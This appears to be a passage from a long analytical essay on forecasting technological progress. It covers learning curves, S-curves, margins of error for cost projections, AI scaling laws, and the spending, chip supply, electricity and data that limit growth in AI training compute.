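Suppose a subsidy doubles the cumulative production that a technology reaches by a certain date. If Wright's law is entirely causal and w is 0.32, the technology will be 20% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. If only half of the effect is causal, as in the wartime data, it will be about 11% cheaper. In the example where all progress comes from suppliers, the subsidy will not make it any cheaper. A government that assumes learning curves are entirely causal will therefore spend too much on production, and may favour technologies whose costs were falling for other reasons.

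A subsidy goes furthest early on, because doubling cumulative production from 1,000 units costs far less than doubling it from a million. Lafond and his colleagues expect subsidies to work only where higher production has substantially lowered costs in the past. By that test, solar farms are much better candidates than wind turbine installation. Another approach, based on McNerney's model, is to redesign a product so that fewer of its parts depend on each other, which would make every later attempt at improvement more likely to succeed.

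When a country pays for learning, other countries also benefit. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that when a country's installation costs differ from the world average, the gap tends to close over about five to seven years, probably because knowledge spreads. They also found that differences in the cost of borrowing explain about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries and about 40% for wind. A government could therefore lower the cost of clean power by making borrowing cheaper, even without any learning.

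They are less convincing on China, whose large-scale manufacturing many people credit with making solar power cheap. The cost of solar electricity fell about 10,000-fold after 1957, including a tenfold fall since 2006. They attribute roughly half of the recent fall to China, and conclude that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total decline. But they measure the decline in dollars, so nearly all of it comes from the years when solar power was extremely expensive. An exponential trend should be measured on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold fall is a quarter of a 10,000-fold fall and China's share is therefore about an eighth of the total.

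Subsidies for buyers can't help a technology that isn't yet on sale, so the cases Funk and Magee describe support paying for research at that stage. Subsidies can even hold back a better design. When the Council on Foreign Relations published its article, standard commercial solar panels converted about 15% of sunlight into electricity, while laboratory devices had exceeded 40%. Every additional order for standard panels makes them cheaper and lowers the price that a more efficient design must match.

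## How long exponential trends last and how far they can be projected

Costs keep falling exponentially only while production or research keeps growing exponentially, and neither can do so forever. Markets become saturated, research budgets can grow only so far, and some designs reach physical limits. It is very hard to tell from a trend's early years when it will end, but forecasters can estimate how wrong their projections are likely to be.

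### S-curves and their ceilings

The simplest model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, the standard example of an S-curve. If f is the present level of performance, L the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

df/dt = r × f × (1 − f/L)

Dividing both sides by f gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − f/L). While f is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. As f approaches L, the term falls to zero and growth stops. The table shows this for a technology that initially doubles every 24 months.

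| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Doubling time at that rate | Years since 1% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 24 months | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 27 months | 7 |
| 25% | 75% | 32 months | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 48 months | 13 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 years | 20 |

When the technology reaches 10% of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened by less than three months, which is less than the differences between published estimates of the doubling time for chips. Yet the technology is then only about six years from half its ceiling.

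Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data from a sigmoid curve contain a lot of information about its initial growth rate and almost none about its ceiling. Better measurement doesn't always help. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point would fit any ceiling at least twice as high as the current level.

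People who fit a logistic curve to a trend that is still growing tend to get a turning point close to the present and a ceiling about twice the current level. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so these are the same mistake. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. The predicted date of peak oil has also kept moving later. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production went on rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that by September 2021.

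Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data, such as the size of the population an epidemic can infect. They tested this on five noisy points from before the turning point of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Both results look better than a real forecaster could expect, because the method considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

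### Trends that stopped

Extending an exponential trend has the opposite bias, because it assumes there is no ceiling. Smil's figures in IEEE Spectrum for the speed of intercontinental travel are an example. Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958, an average gain of 5.6% a year, or a doubling every 12 years. Projecting that trend forward would have given about 28,000 km/h by 2020, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. But the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

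Airliners stopped getting faster because more speed wasn't worth the money, not because it was physically impossible. Concorde, which Smil leaves out, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that only two airlines flew it. The 5.6% figure is an average between two endpoints and covers a switch from ships to aircraft, so it isn't evidence that speed rose smoothly before levelling off.

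Growth in computer memory capacity slowed more gradually. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a 2014 survey by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Hennessy and Patterson on DRAM. The capacity of a DRAM chip doubled every 18 months for 20 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.

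Reading this slowdown as the upper part of an S-curve would have produced a forecast that was far too low. On a logistic curve, a doubling time that has lengthened from 18 months to 48 means that capacity has reached 62.5% of its ceiling and can grow by only another 60%. The capacity of the largest chips instead grew eightfold, from about 4 gigabits in 2010 to 32 gigabits by 2024.

| Measure | Steady stretch | What ended it |
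|---|---|---|
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 58 years, to 1958 | The cost of flying faster than sound |
| Hard drive storage per dollar | About 30 years, to 2011 | Floods in Thailand, at least at first |
| DRAM capacity per chip | About 20 years, to 1998 | Manufacturing difficulties |
| Processor clock speed | About 20 years, to 2004 | The end of Dennard scaling |

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several factories and ended the hard drive trend. No one could have predicted this by extrapolating the trend. Prices rose for a while and were still fairly flat when Rieber and Muehlhauser wrote. They chose their examples to correct the impression that everything in computing improves exponentially, so 20 to 30 years shouldn't be taken as the typical lifespan of a trend.

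### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology approaches its limits, engineers move to another, and that the successive S-curves add up to a lasting exponential. By Kurzweil's count, computing had gone through five technologies by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

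The history of computing supports part of this. Computing kept improving because transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which could never have matched a modern chip. Graphics processors have since kept making calculation cheaper while ordinary processors improved slowly, although both use the same kind of transistor.

However, a successor may arrive too late or not at all. Travel speed also rose through a series of technologies, from steamships to propeller aircraft to jets, until supersonic aircraft failed to take over. It is easy to connect successive technologies into one smooth curve in hindsight, but a forecaster has to know in advance whether the next one will work. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over in the 2010s. Manufacturers now stack some silicon chips, but nanotube computers have not replaced silicon.

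A critic could also suspect that Kurzweil chose his measure because it gave the result he wanted. If a technology has five measures of performance, and each has an independent 30% chance of staying on trend for another decade, there is an 83% chance that at least one will, so someone who picks the measure at the end of the decade will usually find a trend that continued. Other measures can fall off trend quickly. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, used the chip industry's own projections to show clock speed rising exponentially until 2016, but it stalled almost at once.

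His main measure, calculations per dollar, stands up better to this objection. He argued in 2001 that it was the most appropriate measure, and it is closer to what buyers want than clock speed is. Because he chose it in advance, the years after 2001 are a fair test.

Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the best available chips deliver 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or 3.6 × 10^15 for $1,000. This unit counts a calculation on 16-bit numbers as 16 operations, so $1,000 buys about 2.2 × 10^14 such calculations per second, about 90 times less than he predicted, or 50 times less after adjusting for inflation. Calculation did become far cheaper, as Kurzweil expected, but he overestimated the improvement by about six doublings.

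### Whether the doubling time keeps shrinking

Kurzweil's forecast assumed that the exponential trend would continue and also get steeper. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides some statistical support for this. It examines six measures of information technology: storage density, bandwidth and calculation speed, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six records began in the nineteenth century. The paper rejects a constant doubling time for all six measures because the doubling times had become shorter.

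One of the curves they fitted was hyperbolic. Its doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero, at which point performance would be infinite. That is impossible, so a trend of this kind has to break before then.

Nagy and colleagues used data that Christopher Magee and Heebyung Koh had published in 2006, so they did not invent the measures to suit their result. Magee and Koh had concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. The choice of period also matters. A slow exponential followed by a faster one fitted the data about as well as the hyperbola, which is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that computing improved slowly before the Second World War and much faster afterwards. A single speed-up is enough to rule out a constant doubling time over the whole century, but it gives no reason to expect another speed-up.

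The investor Steve Jurvetson told the team that a two-part curve has its own problem, since "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They reduced this risk by letting a statistical procedure choose where the curve breaks. They still warn that curves fitted to past data don't reliably predict the future, and their four types of curve give very different results when extended by a few decades.

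More recent data on the price of computation don't show the doubling time shrinking further. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* found that computation per dollar on the cheapest hardware grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, compared with every four years over the preceding quarter century. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. The later Epoch AI page finds a 37-fold gain per dollar between NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025.

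| Calculations per dollar | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known computers | 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil |
| Best-known computers | About 2001 | 1 year | Kurzweil |
| Hardware in general | Quarter century before the slowdown | 1.2 years | AI Impacts |
| Cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3 to 5 years | AI Impacts |
| Machine-learning processors | To the early 2020s | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
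| NVIDIA P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The figures cover different hardware and kinds of calculation, so the recovery after 2017 may be partly due to differences in what was measured. But all the recent doubling times are longer than the one year Kurzweil gave for 2001. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also include cloud computing and new types of chip, and find that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

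*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the accelerating trend by adding a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and noting that it lies close to the old curve. But the chart covers about 20 powers of ten, so a card that performed ten times worse than the curve would miss it by only a twentieth of the chart's height. This method therefore can't detect the slowdown in the table.

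### How wrong a projection is likely to be

Nobody can read the end of a trend off its early data, but it is possible to measure how badly simple projections have done and to give new ones a suitable margin of error. Farmer and Lafond worked out how to do this. They assume that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + noise

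The more usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and assumes that costs soon return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent. After the Thai floods, for example, a forecaster using the line would have expected hard drive prices to drop back to where they would have been without the floods, while one using the random walk would have expected them to resume falling from their new, higher level.

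To make a forecast, take the latest cost and apply the average yearly change for as many years as needed. The expected size of the error is

error variance ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the data and K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. All of these apply to the logarithm of cost, so a K of 0.15 means that a typical year's change is about 15 percentage points above or below average.

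The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so the total variance after τ years is K²τ. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. The estimate is an average over m noisy years, so its variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so if a forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated trend adds more to its variance than future shocks do.

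Solar panels have a K of 0.15. With 40 years of data, the variance of a ten-year forecast is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/40), or 0.28. Its square root is 0.53, and e^0.53 is 1.7, so the true cost should be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. With five years of data, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/5), or 0.675, and the factor rises to 2.3.

| Years ahead | 40 years of data | 5 years of data | 40 years, corrected | 5 years, corrected |
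|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

The corrected columns allow for one year's noise carrying over into the next, which Farmer and Lafond found necessary. At the historical rate of about 10% a year, solar panels would become 7.4 times cheaper in 20 years. With only five years of data, the typical error is almost as large as the expected improvement. The actual uncertainty is somewhat greater, because five years are also too few to estimate K well.

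The noise level K varies widely across technologies. With 40 years of data, the uncorrected formula gives a typical ten-year error of 7% for milk, a factor of 2.3 for transistors and a factor of 3.8 for DRAM. Fast-improving technologies tend to be noisier. On average, K is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The exact cost of a fast-improving technology is therefore harder to forecast, but forecasting that it will get cheaper is not much harder.

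### How the method did on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies using hindcasts, the method Nagy and colleagues used to compare formulas. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of costs, for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the time horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

The correction for carried-over noise closed this gap at nearly every horizon. It depends on a single number, which Farmer and Lafond set to 0.63 because that value best matched the forecast errors. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. When they estimated the number directly from the cost data, they got only 0.25, which is too low to explain the size of the errors. Something else probably makes forecasts worse than the model allows, and the larger number makes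 up for it.

At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the forecasts, as would happen if some trends were approaching a ceiling. This bias wasn't statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and few technologies had enough data to test it beyond that. Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to 16, which suggests that rates of improvement were stable enough for old data to remain useful. Only five technologies had enough data to test a window of 35 years, so the 40-year columns in the table rely more on the formula than on experience.

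Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to forecast that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have given the same central forecast, but no estimate of how likely it was to fail.

The formula assumes that the underlying rate of improvement never changes, so it can't represent a ceiling. Its margins allow for one only because some of the 53 technologies slowed down during the test. Travel speed improved by 5.6% a year from 1900 to 1958, and a technology improving at that rate would normally have a K of about 0.06. With those data, the corrected formula would have predicted a threefold gain in speed by 1978 and put the chance of no gain at under 1%, but speed stalled. This doesn't refute the method, since a few of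 several hundred technologies should have 1% outcomes, and travel speed is a famous example because it stalled. Still, a forecaster who knows of an approaching limit, such as the cost of supersonic flight, should widen the margins by more than the formula does.

The formula is also less suited to very long periods. Farmer and Lafond note that the acceleration in computing suggests Moore's Law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

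### Forecasts based on production

Knowing how much of a product companies will make might improve the forecast, so Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, in which the change in cost each year depends on the growth in cumulative production. If production grows at a steady rate, the error formula stays the same. If the growth rate changes in future, the τ²/m term is multiplied by roughly the square of the ratio of the future rate to the past rate. Doubling the growth rate makes this term four times as large, because a mistake about how steeply costs fall with production then has twice the effect on the forecast, and the term measures squared error.

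Wright's law barely beat the time trend in their hindcasts, even though they gave it the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Cumulative production is too smooth for the extra information to add much. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much from year to year as that of production itself. For solar panels, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts, with costs falling by 12% a year as long as cumulative production kept growing by 32% a year.

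If cumulative production grew by only 10% a year from now on, panels would still become 70% cheaper in ten years according to the time trend, but 32% cheaper according to Wright's law. A forecaster who sees that a market is nearing saturation therefore has a reason to prefer Wright's law, provided that production causes the fall in cost.

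## The compute, money and algorithms behind AI progress

AI models have improved largely as companies have put more computing into them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. Under Moore's Law, the number of components per chip took over four and a half years to grow fivefold. But most of the growth in training compute came from buying and using more chips, so it can continue only while the supply of money, electricity and chips keeps up.

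### What a scaling law states

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a large set of numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

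A model's loss is its prediction error. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over text the model hasn't seen. If the model always gave the correct token a 50% chance, its loss would be 0.69, and at 10% it would be 2.3. In training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to correct it takes about four more operations. Training compute C is therefore about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

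Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell in a straight line when they plotted it against compute on logarithmic scales. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a line. If developers choose the best model size for their compute, C, loss is proportional to C^−0.05. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and his colleagues noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

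Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into their formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limiting the model's number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited number of tokens, D. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

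The two studies differed on how developers should use additional compute. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on less than twice the data, while Hoffmann's implied increasing both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a graph and found that the constants implied 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula, which does imply about 20, is

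L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, this gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 1.97 before rounding the terms. Only the last two terms can shrink. With 100 times the compute, their sum would fall from 0.16 to 0.07, but the total would fall by only 4.4%.

Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute could halve the total error, but the reducible part falls roughly as C^−0.18, so halving that part takes about 50 times as much compute, not a million times as much.

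Both versions have the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production. Sahal's result therefore applies, so the reducible error falls by a steady percentage each year only if compute grows exponentially.

| Growth in compute per year | Fall in reducible error per year | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25% | 2.4 years |
| 4-fold | 22% | 2.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 15% | 4.2 years |
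| 1.3-fold | 5% | 15 years |

### How far the formula can be trusted

Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and data, which implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the formula predicts. They correct it by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. For models well beyond the fitted range, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another set of runs. An error of 5% is large because it is more than the whole gain from training Chinchilla with 100 times the compute. The two formulas also give best ratios of tokens to parameters for the largest models that differ by a factor of about 100.

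Long extrapolations are uncertain even if the formula is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard method missed the best fit, but on artificial data, predictions from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases 300-fold in about three and a half years, and a 14-fold difference equals more than a year and a half of growth.

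These formulas also describe only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and is trained to favor the methods that succeed. This stage started small, so companies could expand it very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into this later stage on a smaller model. A better model therefore doesn't always need more training compute, so trends in compute are an imperfect guide to trends in ability.

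### Where the extra compute comes from

A company can increase its compute by spending more or by buying chips that do more calculations per dollar. The five largest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers) have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year per dollar. Together, these rates would increase compute 2.2-fold a year. The computing power sold each quarter has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from about sixfold in 2023. This small gap disappears if chips improved by 50% a year per dollar, the rate implied by comparing NVIDIA's chips of 2016 and 2025. Either way, higher spending explains roughly three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic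 scale.

The same growth can also be split into the number of chips and the performance of each. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while Epoch AI found that their cost and power use doubled annually. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, reports that the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, which implies that the performance of each chip grew by about the same factor.

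The largest training runs grew about twice as fast as the supply of chips because each run used a larger share of the world's computing capacity than the one before.

| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |
| Spending on data centres and chips | 1.7-fold |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | about 2-fold |
| All three: compute in the largest run | about 5-fold |

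OpenAI's growth shows the same pattern within one company. Its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to 1.7 million. More electrical power accounts for a factor of 9.5 in that 17-fold growth, and better chips for a factor of only 1.8.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute may not have grown faster than its spending, because demand has pushed up prices. By May 2026, the hourly rent for an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, even though newer chips do more per dollar.

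Counting calculations also misses some of the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI found in November that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for calculation grew 2.6-fold. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, so it has to keep a long record of its work in memory. The number of agents a chip can run depends on its calculating speed, its memory and its links to other chips, all of which improved. The memory and links are expensive, though. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

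### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, although the term also covers gains from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three well-known estimates of the improvement, all about three- or fourfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the cost of running open models, after subtracting the fall in hardware prices, while Epoch AI's estimate concerns the compute needed for training.

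Other estimates range much more widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability and gets a figure nearly 40 times higher. That figure probably overstates how quickly methods improve for the leading company, because a model that catches up with an existing one can learn from its outputs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

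Some of this efficiency may result from growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the older LSTM design for language models with the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in small experiments, but 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. The gain from a change like this grows as companies train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gained by 2023 to two such changes, the move to transformers and Hoffmann's rebalancing of model size and data.

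The main weakness of this result is that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, while the conclusion concerns models trained with 10^23. The paper also leaves out better data, which Ho thinks is responsible for much of the progress. He notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Still, it would be a mistake to multiply fivefold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency and assume that efficiency would keep growing at that rate if compute stopped growing.

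### Whether AI has the advantages that chips had

Chips had a physical rule that made them better as they shrank, sales that paid for the next generation, a timetable that suppliers shared, and physical limits that were still far off. Of these four advantages, AI has a strong version of only one, sales that pay for the next generation.

A larger AI model predicts better but, unlike a smaller transistor, costs more to make and run. A scaling law describes how much a model improves as a company spends more, while Dennard scaling gave customers more computing for the same money. Engineers also knew why Dennard scaling worked, but nobody has a comparable explanation for language models. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why loss follows a power law. AI does benefit from whatever improvements in chips continue, but they are the smallest factor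 in its growth.

The link between sales and investment has been stronger in AI than it ever was in the chip industry, where factory costs outgrew sales. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026. Their revenue grew more than fourfold a year, slightly faster than their spending on compute. But three years is a short record, and the two companies don't pay for most of the buildings and chips upfront. The hyperscalers cover much of that upfront cost, and Epoch AI found that their operating cash flow was growing by only 23% a year while their capital spending grew by 70%.

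AI has no equivalent of the semiconductor roadmap, although long contracts provide some of the same coordination. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic committed to renting Google's AI chips for five years, while the cloud company Fluidstack leased data centre space for it, for ten years in at least one case. Builders and lenders can then be fairly sure of having a customer. However, a contract only coordinates the companies that sign it, and a memory maker or an electricity company can't use it to learn what everyone else will need in 2030. Scaling laws may also help, because a company can use them to estimate roughly what a larger model will achieve before paying for one. But they don't include dates, so suppliers can't use them to synchronise their work as they did with the roadmap.

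AI training compute has less room to grow than chip density had. Doubling a chip's density didn't require twice as much silicon, so chip makers could keep doing it for decades without using up anything scarce. Each doubling of training compute uses more of the world's chips, electricity and capital, except for the part that comes from better hardware. Growth was easy while AI used only a tiny share of these resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% after five years, and soon after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

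### How long the inputs can keep growing

Money is the hardest limit to get around. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Another four years of 70% growth would take it to $6.5 trillion in 2030, over 5% of current world output. To keep the world's AI compute growing fourfold a year with chips that improve by 30% a year, companies would have to roughly triple their spending every year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then grow to about $29 trillion in 2030, or roughly a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace would be feasible only if AI itself greatly sped up the economy.

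Analysts expect far less. The consensus on Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth from then until 2030. These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because recent ones have been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. But analysts are probably right that growth will slow, since the hyperscalers can no longer pay for everything from their own cash. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

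Borrowing can postpone the problem. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, most of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that finance won't be the immediate limit. But the chip company Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that debt and 8.5% on the part Broadcom didn't back, which also ranks lower for repayment. The arrangement works as long as suppliers have good credit and customers keep growing. If AI revenue fell, the same few companies would both lose sales and owe money.

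Training runs could keep growing after total spending levelled off. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest model of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when the report came out, on hardware costing some $200 billion. That is less than a fifth of what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend that year. A single run used about 2.5% of the installed AI chips, and if runs continue to grow twice as fast as the supply, one run would use the whole supply in a little over five years. Developers would have to stop expanding runs this fast well before then, because they also need chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* already expects a shortage of compute for agents that handle long texts.

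Electricity is more of a local limit than a global one. *AI in 2030* expects the power needed by frontier AI to grow 2.1-fold a year, but expects all AI data centres to account for only about 1 to 2% of world electricity demand by 2030. Getting a gigawatt to one site is harder, because it takes a large grid connection, permits and a builder. This is partly why Anthropic's new capacity is spread over five sites from several developers. The need for permits also makes local opposition a real constraint, because a company can't make up for a lost permit just by paying more for chips. Epoch AI counts tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030.

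Human-written text may run out sooner. Under Hoffmann's rule, data has to grow as the square root of compute. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list used 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would ideally use about 40 trillion tokens, and one with 1,000 times the compute would need about 1,300 trillion. Epoch AI thinks human text might run out by 2030, but not data in general, since developers can add images and video and use models to generate text. Reinforcement learning also turns compute into training data, because the model produces its own attempts. This works best for tasks where a program can check the answer, so data could still limit progress in fields where checking is slow or expensive.

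| Input | Recent growth per year | How long this rate could last |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold | To about 2027 |
| Computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 4-fold | To between 2028 and 2030 |
| Compute in the largest training run | about 5-fold | To about 2030 |
| Electricity for frontier AI | about 2-fold | To about 2030, if enough sites get permits |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7-fold | To about 2030, but not with human text alone |
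| Calculations per dollar | 1.3-fold | Possibly beyond 2030 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | perhaps 3-fold | Unknown, and partly dependent on compute |

The dates assume that no recession or war interrupts the supply of chips, and that AI doesn't speed up the economy enough to pay for more. After those dates, compute would keep growing, but more slowly. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add new chips to the ones they already had, and compute would grow quickly for a few years. In the long run it would grow only about as fast as chips improve. If compute grew 30% a year, the reducible error in Hoffmann's formula would take 15 years to halve instead of two and a half, unless better algorithms and data made up the difference.

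## How regular the measured trends in AI capability are

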